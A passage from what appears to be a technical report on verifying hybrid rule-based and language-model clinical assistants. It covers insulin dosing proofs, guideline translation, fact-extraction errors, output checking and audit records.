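The readings and the dose are left open, so the solver must consider every possible value. Whenever a reading is below 70, the first rule sets the new dose to the current dose minus 2. A counterexample would therefore require a number that gets larger when 2 is subtracted from it, and no such number exists. This proves the property for every combination of readings and doses, including those a tester might not think to try. If somebody moved "High average" to the top of the table, the proof would fail and the solver would return a counterexample, perhaps a dose of 20 with readings of 60, 190 and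 200, which the program would raise to 22.

This proof covers one decision at a time. To check what happens over several days, the developer can use a model checker, which starts from an initial state and follows every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose the insulin program runs every morning. A single reading of 62 stays among the last three readings for three mornings, so "Low reading" applies three times and the dose falls from 20 to 18, 16 and then 14 units. Each decision satisfies the property, but one low reading has cut the dose by 30%. Similarly, a week of high readings would raise the dose by 70%, to 34 units, although every step stayed under the 20% cap.

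The developer could fix these faults by counting each low reading only once and requiring three new readings before another increase. The word "after" would still need a definition, because the program may raise the dose again once the low reading is no longer among the last three. If the clinician wants a week without increases, the program has to store the date of the low reading, and the property has to include the one-week period.

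Researchers have applied such methods to whole guidelines. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) mentions earlier work with model checking and with interactive theorem proving, in which a specialist guides the proof. The paper explores automatic proof instead, because guideline developers had no verification methods they could readily use at the time. The small set of numerical rules in a dosing program is much easier to check than a guideline for an entire disease.

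### Rules that work with degrees

Patients' descriptions of their symptoms are rarely as exact as a glucose reading. Fan and colleagues give the example of a man with "on-and-off chest heaviness" and "mild breathlessness". Their system uses a language model to turn such phrases into fuzzy facts, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for how well the description fits, such as 0.8 for chest pain. A rule applies if the combined weight of its conditions is above 0.4. In the example, stable angina scores 0.72 and a heart attack 0.10. If a cardiologist finds the pain untypical and lowers its weight, the angina score falls to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of immediate angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

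Adding fuzzy weights and probabilities to plain rules made the diagnoses more accurate. On a public set of symptom descriptions with one known diagnosis each, the share of cases where the right disease ranked first rose from 37.4% to 44.8%. On real questions from patients on the iCliniq website, it rose from 32.6% to 42.0%, still below the 48.6% that GPT-4o achieved without any rules.

Such rules are harder to check. A clinician can say whether 70 is the right threshold for a low reading, but it is hard to say whether a "tight belt" around the chest deserves 0.8 or 0.7. The result also depends on how the program combines weights, commonly by taking the smaller one or by multiplying them. With weights of 0.55 and 0.60, the smaller is 0.55, so the rule applies, but the product is 0.33, so it doesn't. A solver can do this arithmetic and prove that a rule never applies below 0.4, but a doctor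 learns little from that proof about which patients the rule will miss.

The weights can also change after every case. A disease's score is the sum of the weights that link it to the patient's symptoms. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, the right disease scores 1.1 and a wrong one 1.2, and the designers want the right one to lead by 0.1. The program divides the shortfall of 0.2 among the four weights involved, adding 0.05 to each of the right disease's weights and subtracting 0.05 from each of the wrong one's. The right disease now scores 1.2 and the wrong one 1.1, but the program will diagnose the next patient with different rules from the ones that somebody checked. Fan and colleagues save a dated copy of every version so that an auditor can find out why a diagnosis changed. Any proof has to be run again for the new version.

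Ranking diagnoses by probability can hide a rare but dangerous disease. The system multiplies the strength of the best rule for each disease by how common the disease is. A rule applies only if its strength is above 0.4, and no strength can exceed 1, so the evidence can favour one disease over another by a factor of 2.5 at most. A disease 200 times rarer than another would still come out at least 80 times less probable. This could hide rare emergencies such as aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, which Fan and colleagues expect strong evidence to keep visible in the ranking. A rule that sends every patient with certain warning signs to emergency care would protect patients with these emergencies better, and a solver could check it.

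### What a proof does not cover

A proof applies only to the rules as written. If someone had typed 50 instead of 70 in the insulin table, a solver would prove just as easily that the dose never rises after a reading below 50. The proof also wouldn't catch a reading that the system misheard. Fox told MIRI that existing safety techniques can reduce errors in situations that designers anticipate, but he saw no convincing reason to think they could guarantee the safety of a system that faces hazards nobody foresaw.

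Guidelines also contain terms that call for judgement. The COVID-19 model includes an enquiry about whether the patient "seems ill". NICE advises doctors to "consider" an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over with weight loss and at least one of seven other problems, such as back pain or new diabetes. The age and the list translate easily into a rule, but "consider" leaves the decision to the doctor. A program that talks to patients directly has to either recommend the scan, leave it out, or pass the question on to someone else. When Sutton and colleagues worked through the British guideline on high blood pressure, they found several ambiguities that needed further clinical input. They also deliberately left some choices out of the program. For example, if a patient needed a second drug, the general practitioner chose it, because the team thought this would help win the confidence of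 the people involved.

Rules that are sound on their own can clash in a patient with several diseases. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) ran the solver Z3 on recommendations about SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They found 37 pairs that contradicted each other outright and 2,442 that conflicted in particular contexts. For a patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure, for example, protecting the kidneys in the long term can conflict with keeping the circulation safe now. The solver can find such a pair, but a clinician has to decide which aim comes first. People also had to correct errors in the translated recommendations before the solver could give useful results.

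Rules also go out of date. By the time the COVID-19 model was published, the guidance had changed significantly. One decision about escalating care worked for patients assessing themselves, but the team replaced it with three others for consultations with a doctor. PROforma made such edits riskier because the author had to write an argument twice if it counted for one option and against another, and an editor could easily update only one copy. After any edit, the developer has to repeat the checks and proofs, because the old ones apply only to the old rules.

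### Language models that draft the rules

Language models can now do much of the translation of guidelines into rules. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 list the medical terms in a guideline, define the relations between them and then write the rules. This produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently compared every rule with the original text, using a version of the rules in structured English.

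Most of the pancreatic translations were judged correct, but only about 55% of the lung ones were. Invented content was rare. The most common fault was a missing detail in a rule that otherwise looked right, such as the word "urgent" or the reason a patient was under surveillance. The model also had trouble with sequences, and repeatedly failed to represent the drainage in "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct" as a separate step. Some statements, such as one that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan, produced no rule because they do not concern an individual patient.

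The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written cases. On average, 89% of the program's recommendations for a patient were right, but it produced only 77% of those it should have made. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to facts that the model missed or added when it read the cases. The published results for each patient also show that the program missed one recommendation for all seven patients who should have received it, a pattern hidden by the averages. The cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest never ran.

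Automatic checks catch a different set of mistakes. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) discard any recommendation they cannot express as a condition and an action. They turn the rest into decision trees and then into code, and check that the code runs on sample inputs and agrees with the tree. If the tree misstates the guideline, the code will reproduce the error and still agree with the tree.

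Lu and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write the code for their lung cancer rules. They then checked the code using structural tests, test cases based on the guidelines and their own review, which they say does not amount to independent clinical validation. Their results suggest that it is worth turning the rules into code instead of pasting them into a prompt. Given the same facts about each patient, the program chose the treatment situation that matched the clinician's plan 79.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% for a small language model that received the guideline's rules word for word.

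A clinician reviewing drafted rules should start from the guideline and check each rule for omissions. A rule that has lost the word "urgent" reads well, runs without errors and conflicts with no other rule, so a solver or a quick reading is unlikely to reveal the omission.

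## Getting from the patient's words to the rules and back

In a hybrid system, a neural model usually supplies the facts to the rules and may also word the decision, so a patient can get dangerous advice even when a clinician has checked every rule. Errors in the facts are harder to catch than errors in the wording, because the rule engine cannot detect a wrong fact, whereas a program can at least compare the finished reply with the decision it should convey.

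### Filling in the fields

The simplest way to turn the patient's words into input for the rules is to use a form. The designer writes a schema that lists the fields and gives the type, unit and permitted values for each, and the model fills in the fields from what the patient has said. The insulin rules in the previous section need five fields. A program can reject "quite high" as a glucose value because that field takes only a number.

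How well the model fills in the form depends a good deal on how the designer describes each field. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation for an Amazon cloud checking tool, ranks these descriptions as the biggest influence on translation accuracy. In its example, a field for length of service expects months. If the description is only "How long the employee has worked", the model may not convert "2 years" to 24. Glucose has the same problem, since a patient who reports 8.4 in a country that uses mmol/L has a reading of about 151 mg/dL.

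AWS also advises designers to merge near-duplicate fields, such as "fasting glucose" and "morning glucose", and to use separate yes-or-no fields for things that can occur together. A single field that offers either thirst or blurred vision would record only one of them for a patient who has both.

Large language models are good at this kind of reading. Tayal and Di Eugenio report a study in which 20 African American patients in hospital with heart failure used two assistants that answered questions about the salt in food. One assistant used rules to get the salt value right, and the other ran on a large language model. The language model filled in the fields more accurately, made fewer speech errors and needed fewer clarifications, but the rule-based assistant completed more tasks and gave more accurate answers. This is a fair argument for using a large model to interpret what the patient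 says and rules to calculate the answer.

### Translating statements into logic

Some of what patients say does not fit a field. "I take half if I skip breakfast, unless I'm going running" is a rule, and a program can reason from it only after a model has turned it into a logical formula. Researchers call this step autoformalisation. It also lets a system check a finished reply against a written policy.

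Two systems from 2023 established the basic approach. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had a model translate each problem into one of four formal languages, ran a solver suited to that language, and turned the result back into an ordinary answer. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, GPT-4 got 78.9% right with the solver and 70.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. The solver helped most on problems that needed many steps. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, used only first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" or "some" things. They had the model translate each problem ten times, ran a theorem prover on every version, and took the most common verdict (true, false or uncertain). With GPT-4, LINC correctly answered 98.3% of a set of artificial problems. On FOLIO it scored 72.5%, compared with 75.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, a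 difference that could be due to chance.

In both LINC and Logic-LM, the solver could not run some of the translations. In LINC, 13% of GPT-4's formulas contained a syntax error, as did 38% of those from a much smaller model. These errors are easy to notice because the program stops. Logic-LM sends the solver's error message back to the model and asks for a correction. On FOLIO, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of the ones that ran did not improve (80.4% before, 79.9% after). A well-formed formula can misstate the problem without triggering an error message. In one of Logic-LM's failures, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above", and the solver accepted the result.

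If a translation still won't run, Logic-LM falls back on the model's own chain-of-thought answer. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a clinic the language model would make the decision in the cases where the patient's words were hardest to translate, and the patient would have no way of knowing. An auditor should check what a hybrid system does when translation fails. Asking the patient again or handing over to a person is safer than a silent fallback.

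Translations also lose information. One LINC problem stated that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry had read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry had gained knowledge, because the model's translation omitted the fact that Harry was a person. In another, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not infer that the man was German. A medical system could make the same mistake by storing "tight chest on the stairs" as one symbol that no rule about chest pain mentions. LINC's prover would at least return "uncertain". A program in a logic language that treats anything unrecorded as false, like the one in the cancer guidelines described earlier, would conclude that the patient had no chest pain.

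Models and methods have both improved a great deal since 2023. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tests a method that translates a model's proof into logic and checks it one derivation at a time. Averaged over five language models, it was more accurate than every alternative on FOLIO and a second set, ProverQA. The share of the proof that passes the check also indicates how far to trust the model's answer. The paper still names translation as the bottleneck, and its tests do not include reasoning about arithmetic or time, which a dosing program needs most.

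### Translations that run and mean something else

A translation that runs but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous than one that fails to run, because the system continues with the error. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, examined 950 translations that language models had produced and a solver could run. They compared each with a reference formula and counted the two as equivalent if each implied the other. In 260 cases, the translation led to the same verdict as the reference but was not equivalent to it.

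For example, suppose the correct formula in the insulin rules is "some reading is below 70" and the model writes "some reading is above 70". A solver that checks whether any patient could satisfy the formula will return "yes" for both. Singh and colleagues prove that, in general, if two formulas get the same verdict, no score based only on that verdict can distinguish them.

They then compared methods for spotting the unfaithful translations. They rated each method by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen faithful translation above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

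- The solver's verdict scored 0.500, as the proof requires.
- Agreement among five repeated attempts scored 0.863.
- A language model that they trained to judge translations scored 0.961, or 0.955 after they removed problems whose text also appeared in its training data.

On a smaller set, translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original text scored only 0.578. All these figures depend on the reference formulas, so a correct translation may count as wrong if it is organised differently or adds something the reference left out.

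### A low reading that raises the dose

The insulin rules take only numbers as input, so the patient's words don't have to be translated into logic, but a single wrong number can produce a wrong dose. For example, a patient who takes 20 units has fasting readings of 152 and 148. On the third morning the patient tells a voice assistant "uh, sixty-five", and the speech recogniser transcribes it as 165.

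| | What the patient said | What the program stored |
|---|---|---|
| Third reading | 65 | 165 |
| Mean | (152 + 148 + 65) / 3 = 121.7 | (152 + 148 + 165) / 3 = 155 |
| First rule that applies | "Low reading" | "High average" |
| New dose | 20 − 2 = 18 units | 20 + 2 = 22 units |
| Alert to the clinician | Yes | No |

A patient whose glucose is already too low gets more insulin, which lowers it further, and the clinician is not notified. The rules worked as their author intended. The proof that the dose never rises after a low reading still holds, because the program never received a low reading. Anyone reading the rule trace would find three ordinary readings, a correct mean and a permitted increase.

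Errors that are rare for each fact add up over a conversation. Suppose the assistant also asks whether the patient has fasted, which makes six facts, and that it gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

0.99⁶ ≈ 94.1%

so 5.9% of conversations contain at least one wrong fact. If the assistant confirms every fact with the patient and this catches 80% of the errors, the error rate for each fact falls from 1% to 0.2%, and

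1 − 0.998⁶ ≈ 1.2%

of conversations still contain one. In 1,000 conversations, confirmation would reduce the number with a wrong fact from about 59 to 12. A patient who gave six new facts every morning for 30 days would still have about a 30% chance of at least one uncorrected error during the month, compared with 84% without confirmation.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A speech recogniser that is less accurate for one patient's accent may get several of that patient's facts wrong and almost none of anyone else's. If each of six facts is wrong in 1% of conversations, the share of conversations with at least one error is between 1%, if the errors always occur together, and 6%, if they never do. The average error rate can look acceptable while a few patients repeatedly get wrong advice, so a clinic should measure extraction errors by patient group as well as overall.

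### Catching a wrong fact

There are five main remedies, and they would not all have caught the misheard reading.

| Remedy | Effect on the 65 that became 165 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back to the patient | Catches it if the patient listens and objects | A number that the patient misread or misremembered |
| Plausibility limits | Misses it, since 165 is a common reading | Any wrong value inside the limits |
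| Agreement between repeated translations | Misses it if every model works from the same transcript | Mistakes that the models share |
| Abstention | Misses it unless something signals doubt | Confident mistakes |
| Data from the meter | Avoids it, because the meter sends 65 | Symptoms, and readings from another person or time |

**Read-back** works best when the program repeats the stored value in a fixed sentence. Reading the digits one by one is safer, because "a hundred and sixty-five" ends with the same sounds as "sixty-five". People who have to confirm everything may start to say yes without listening, so the engine can help choose which facts to confirm by rerunning the rules with each likely mishearing. Replacing 165 with 65 changes the dose from 22 units to 18, so the assistant should confirm that reading, but replacing 152 with 153 leaves the dose unchanged. The 80% in the calculation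 above is an assumption, and a developer could measure the real figure by planting errors in test calls.

Programs can do something similar without the patient. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a rule into logic, the result back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 66% of the rules passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and the body of law. When the formulas differed, a model identified and repaired the faulty step, which raised the pass rate to as much as 95%.

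Passing is only moderate evidence of a faithful translation. A separate language model compared the English versions and judged that about 16% of the rules that passed had changed in meaning, compared with 28% of those that failed. That comparison is itself unreliable on legal text. The method also cannot detect an omission that occurs in both formulas. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too. The rules that no repair could fix often had exceptions, or thresholds that depended on another quantity. The insulin table has such a threshold, the cap of 20% of the current dose.

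**Plausibility limits** take little effort to add and catch gross errors, such as a reading of 1,650 or a value in the wrong unit. AWS's tool lets designers write them as rules that always hold, such as one that an account balance cannot be negative. A limit on sudden changes would do harm here. After readings of 152 and 148, the program would accept the false 165 as normal but query the patient whose reading really was 65.

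**Repeated translation** helps when the patient's words are clear but their meaning is ambiguous. LINC's vote compares only verdicts, but comparing the formulas works better. Neither method will catch a misheard number, because three language models given a transcript containing "165" will all output 165. A voice system would therefore need a second speech recogniser working from the sound.

**Abstention** means that the system makes no decision when it has reason to doubt the facts. In AWS's tool, the designer sets the share of models that must agree. If too few do, the tool returns two competing interpretations and a situation in which they would lead to different results. That situation can become a question for the patient: "Is half your dose 10 units, or half of what you took last night?" The "Missing fact" rule in the insulin table works this way. Requiring more of the models to agree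 leads to more questions but fewer wrong facts.

Some systems warn the user that a translation may be wrong but continue anyway. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool in which users add facts and rules in plain English and a model proposes a formal version, which may differ between runs of the same request. A second model call reviews the proposal and lists possible mismatches, but these warnings do not block it. That suits an expert exploring a scenario. A patient would be less able to judge such a warning, so a dosing program should stop when the review lists a possible mismatch.

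With **data from the meter**, the most important number does not pass through the speech recogniser or the language model. The program still has to check the date and owner of each reading, and the patient still has to say whether they have eaten or have blurred vision. For the insulin service, the best arrangement is probably to take readings from the meter, read back anything the patient says that could change the dose, and leave the dose unchanged if what the patient says conflicts with the meter reading.

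### Putting the decision into words

Suppose the engine has the right facts and has lowered the dose to 18 units. The reply can come from a fixed template, from a model that rewords an approved message, or from a model that writes freely before a program checks the result.

A mistake in a **fixed template**, such as "Your new dose is 18 units" with only the number changing, will be the same for every patient, so a single test can find it. ABDA-NL builds all its explanations this way, from a glossary, and they still work if the language model is unavailable. Tayal and Di Eugenio found that their template-based assistant was easier to control but less flexible than ChatGPT. They could not predict whether ChatGPT's replies would mention the amount of salt.

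In a **constrained paraphrase**, the model receives the decision and rewrites the message, perhaps in simpler words or with some reassurance. A program then checks that the reply contains "18 units" and no other dose. This check would accept "You could go down to 18 units if you feel unwell", even though it turns an instruction into an option. A safer version locks the sentence with the dose and lets the model write only the text around it, although careless wording there can still weaken the instruction.

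**Free generation** handles unexpected questions best but leaves the most to check. The model may add a fact, omit a warning or answer a question that the rules don't cover, and the checker has to find these problems in text that has no fixed form.

Whichever method the designer chooses, the reply should state the reading the dose is based on. If the reply is "This morning's reading was 165, so your new dose is 22 units", a patient whose reading was actually 65 has one more chance to notice the error than if the reply gave only the dose.

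### What the checks measure and miss

Hasan and colleagues' appointment assistant, CareConnect, uses hand-written patterns in English and Arabic to screen messages for emergencies and medical questions. A message that matches a pattern gets a prepared reply and never reaches the language model, so there is no generated text to check. For all other messages, the model can act only through eight tools, such as those for booking and cancelling, and a program validates each call before it reaches the database.

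The team tested CareConnect on 680 synthetic scenarios, and it completed 91.8% of them. It passed 144 of the 150 safety scenarios (96.0%). Hasan and colleagues do not explain the six safety failures, although missing a heart attack would be far more serious than giving a clumsy refusal. They attribute most failures across the whole test to conflicting requests, long conversations and ambiguous dates. The safety scenarios included clear emergencies such as chest pain and difficulty breathing, but a real patient may describe chest pain as an elephant sitting on them, which the patterns could miss.

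The model made 3,462 tool calls, 94.8% of them correct, and validation stopped all the wrong ones before they could corrupt the database. Some failures came from expressions such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. Validation can confirm that an appointment exists on a given Friday, but not that the patient meant that Friday. The 96.0% figure comes from an assistant that books appointments and gives no clinical advice, so it does not indicate how a dosing or symptom service would perform.

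A second approach checks the finished text against its source. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system from the University of Bamberg that helps an expert write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. The system does not talk to patients, but its method would carry over to a written reply. Before the model writes, rules check that the input is sufficient. For a description of the damage, for example, the expert must supply either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a damage description and the party involved. This prevents the model from inventing a missing serial number.

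After the model writes a section, the program compares it with the input, using a different method for each type of content. Dates, numbers and identifiers must match exactly except for format, so it would accept "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03" but flag an identifier that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. For ordinary sentences, it measures similarity of meaning, partly with a neural model. It compares in both directions, so it can find details that the model left out or made up.

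| What the program checked | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input, before generation | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The exact comparison still missed 17% of the invented values. It can compare only what the program has recognised as a date or an identifier, which depends on how many patterns its designers have written. Invented statements are harder to detect because they can closely resemble the true ones. For a health service, the 65% is the most worrying figure, because a missing statement might be the one that tells the patient when to call an ambulance, which a template would always include.

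These rates come from 100 runs of each component on test texts in which the researchers had planted or removed content. They did not test the system with individual parts switched off, so how much each part contributed is uncertain. A single expert timed six reports, three with the system and three without. Total working time fell by 30% with the system, but final review took twice as long. The checks had reduced the amount of writing, and the expert used part of the time saved to read the model's text more carefully.

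Amazon's automated reasoning checks go further and try to prove that a reply follows from a written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which people can review and correct. After a chatbot drafts an answer, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. If the translations agree, a solver checks the conclusions against the rules. The verdict is "valid" only if the answer must be true given the premises. If the answer could be true or false, the tool returns an example where it is true and one where it is false, which shows what the answer left out.

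An and colleagues tested the checker on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, using uncorrected rules. It wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions, which they report as 99.4% soundness. But this figure counts refusals as sound, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers the checker approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

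| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Decisions with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5 |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 1 |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | Not reported |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 696 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 1,149 |

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), advertises the figure in its title. That figure is much closer to the tool's soundness than to its share of right verdicts, which was 42.4% at the strictest setting in the later test. A hospital buying the tool might mistake the 99% for the share of right verdicts.

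An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a refusal is not a failure, since a chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, but the same checker gave the feedback and judged the result. On the benchmark questions, soundness after revision was only 89.9% when a panel of language models judged the answers, though the panel also makes mistakes.

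Human review of the rules seems to help more. After people had spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, the checker approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and none of 18 wrong ones instead of 2. These numbers are small, and the reviewers could see some of the test questions while they worked. They found that the model had failed to connect a general rule with exceptions listed in a later passage, an error familiar to anyone who has translated a clinical guideline into rules.

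Several limits matter for healthcare. The wrong answers in the benchmark came from mechanical changes to correct ones, such as deleting a condition, and real chatbots may make subtler mistakes. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds, which is a long silence in a telephone call. A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of a reply that the models translated. In an example from AWS, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no field for fake notes, the tool may approve the statement. It will probably list the note as untranslated, but the developer has to write code to check this list.

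Such a check also cannot correct a mistake in the information passed to the rules. If the conversation contains a reading of 165, the reply "your new dose is 22 units" follows from the insulin rules, and the checker should approve it even if the patient's actual reading was different. *VeriCoT* (2025), which applies the same idea to each step of a model's chain of thought, acknowledges a similar limit. Its method can prove that the translated reasoning follows from its premises, but it cannot guarantee that the original text or the premises are correct.

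Probabilities are one way to handle uncertain readings of a reply. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a neural model estimates the probability that a request and its reply have certain properties, and a logic program combines these estimates according to written safety rules. On a public set of test prompts, this method let through far fewer unsafe replies than a language model acting as judge. Like the mental-health guardrail of Lyu and colleagues, it also refused more harmless requests.

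A reply can pass a perfect logical check and still mislead the patient. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people routinely infer more from a sentence than it strictly implies. Suppose all three of a patient's readings were below 70 and the assistant says "Some of your readings were low." This is logically true because "some" does not exclude "all", but most patients would conclude that the other readings were fine. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to catch such sentences, because the models tend to draw the same unwarranted conclusions as people.

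## Recording a decision so that it can be replayed and tested

Some patients will get bad advice even if a clinic checks its rules and extraction carefully, and someone will have to work out why from what the system stored at the time. An outsider must be able to use that record to answer the four audit questions: what happened, what caused it, whether it would happen again, and what would have changed the outcome.

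### What to store

In the insulin example from the previous section, the speech recogniser turned "sixty-five" into 165, so the rules raised the dose instead of lowering it. A full record of that call would have these entries:

| Entry | In this call | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The audio of "uh, sixty-five", with the date and time | Whether the patient or the recogniser got the number wrong |
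| Extracted facts, with the words behind each | Third reading = 165, from "165" in the transcript | Which stage introduced the error |
| Confirmations | No read-back | Whether the patient had a chance to object |
| Versions | The recogniser, language model, rules and templates in use that morning | Which system to test |
| Prompts, settings and retrieved text | The instructions and documents that went into the language model | What else could have influenced the model |
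| Rules | "Low reading" does not apply to 152, 148 and 165; "High average" applies (mean 155) | Why the dose went up |
| Checks | No guardrail triggered | Whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| Reply | "Your new dose is 22 units" | What the patient heard |
| Human action | No alert and no review | Who could have stepped in |

The record should include the rules that did not apply. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) describes a program for sorting genetic variants that stores every rule it evaluated, the values it used, whether each condition held, and which rule determined the result. In the insulin call, the entry for "Low reading" shows that the program compared 165 with 70, so the auditor can next check whether 165 was correct.

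*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an empty field may mean that nothing happened, that the recorder missed the event, or that an older version of the log stored it differently. The system should therefore write "no read-back" explicitly when there was none, and each record should include the version of its format.

Some of the evidence concerns people's decisions about the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital group where follow-up of abnormal test results has been slow, often after doctors used an AI assistant to draft their notes. Investigators would need to know which version of the assistant and which prompt templates were active, who had approved the wider rollout, and how often doctors accepted drafts almost unedited. In many organisations these details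 are spread across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

An outsider also needs some assurance that nobody has rewritten the record since the complaint. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a ledger for AI systems that coordinate care, such as transfers to nursing facilities. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's data. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Their program checked 100,000 entries in 0.66 seconds. An administrator could still delete the latest entries, so the team also proposes publishing the latest hash to an outside witness. They have tested ClinGuard on past hospital data but not in live care.

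### Auditing one complaint

Suppose the patient's daughter complains that the assistant raised the insulin dose after a low reading. In the hybrid system, the audit might go like this:

1. The auditor finds the call and confirms from the stored reply that the assistant advised 22 units.
2. The auditor runs that morning's rules on the stored facts and gets 22 units again, so the engine applied the rules as written.
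3. The rules match the version that the clinician approved, so the auditor checks the facts. The first two readings agree with the patient's meter. The third is 165 in the transcript and 65 in the audio.
4. The auditor changes 165 to 65 and reruns the rules. The result is 18 units and an alert, so the mishearing caused the increase.
5. The auditor runs similar recordings through the recogniser to see how often it makes this mistake, and searches the records for other spoken readings that changed a dose without a read-back.

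In an end-to-end system with the same recogniser, the auditor can still find the misheard number by comparing the audio with the transcript, but showing that it caused the dose increase takes more work. Suppose the model raises the dose in 92 of 100 runs of the conversation, but in only 3 of 100 after the auditor corrects 165 to 65. The mishearing very probably caused the increase. The model also has a second fault, because it sometimes raises the dose even when it has the correct low reading.

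In the hybrid, the auditor could trace a fault like that to a particular rule or to the order of the rules. With the end-to-end model, the auditor can only keep varying the conversation. If the patient had also remarked that "it's been high all week", deleting the remark might reduce the 3 increases to none, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Adding an instruction to the prompt might fix the problem, but it might also change replies to other patients, so the developer would have to test those again.

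Noora Health is a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month from families in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes two systems it has used to flag emergencies for the nurses. In the first, a language model made each decision and wrote a rationale for it. Staff could only analyse the model's mistakes by reading the rationales one at a time, which was impractical with so many messages. In its replacement, TRACE, a model extracts symptoms and context, and a rule engine decides whether the message is an emergency.

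The team traced four of TRACE's errors to their source:

| Message | Cause | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman's blood pressure is 167 (missed emergency) | The rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk | Clinicians |
| A pregnancy has gone past the due date (missed emergency) | The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy | Clinicians |
| A woman asks what to do if her unborn baby has swelling on the lungs (false alarm) | The model recorded the mother as having trouble breathing | Machine-learning team |
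| Bleeding continues a month after a caesarean (false alarm) | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding | Clinicians |

These examples are not a timed comparison of audits, but clinicians have also added 48 rules on their own since TRACE went live in June 2026. The separation did not make the system measurably more accurate. In a test of 427 messages, TRACE caught 81.0% of the emergencies, and the same model with the rules pasted into its prompt caught 83.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. TRACE also costs 1.5 times as much per query. Jagga and colleagues see this as an obstacle to growth, although on their figures the difference is about $16.50 a month for 50,000 queries.

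### Replaying a decision

Replaying a decision means running the system again on the same recorded inputs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that testers should report which conditions they repeated and what they compared, because a system can reach the same decision by different steps. For insulin advice, an auditor would mainly compare the dose and the alert, and could ignore small differences in wording.

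A rule engine gives the same decision every time it gets the same facts and rules. Some of these facts are easy to overlook, such as the date and the patient's current dose. If an auditor replays the insulin call a month later and the program looks up the latest dose instead of the original one, the decision may differ only because the dose has changed. ClinGuard therefore takes a time-stamped copy of the input before the AI proposes anything, and records which build of the checking program produced the decision.

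A language model is harder to replay. Developers can set its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token (a word or part of a word). At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same message should produce the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

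The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

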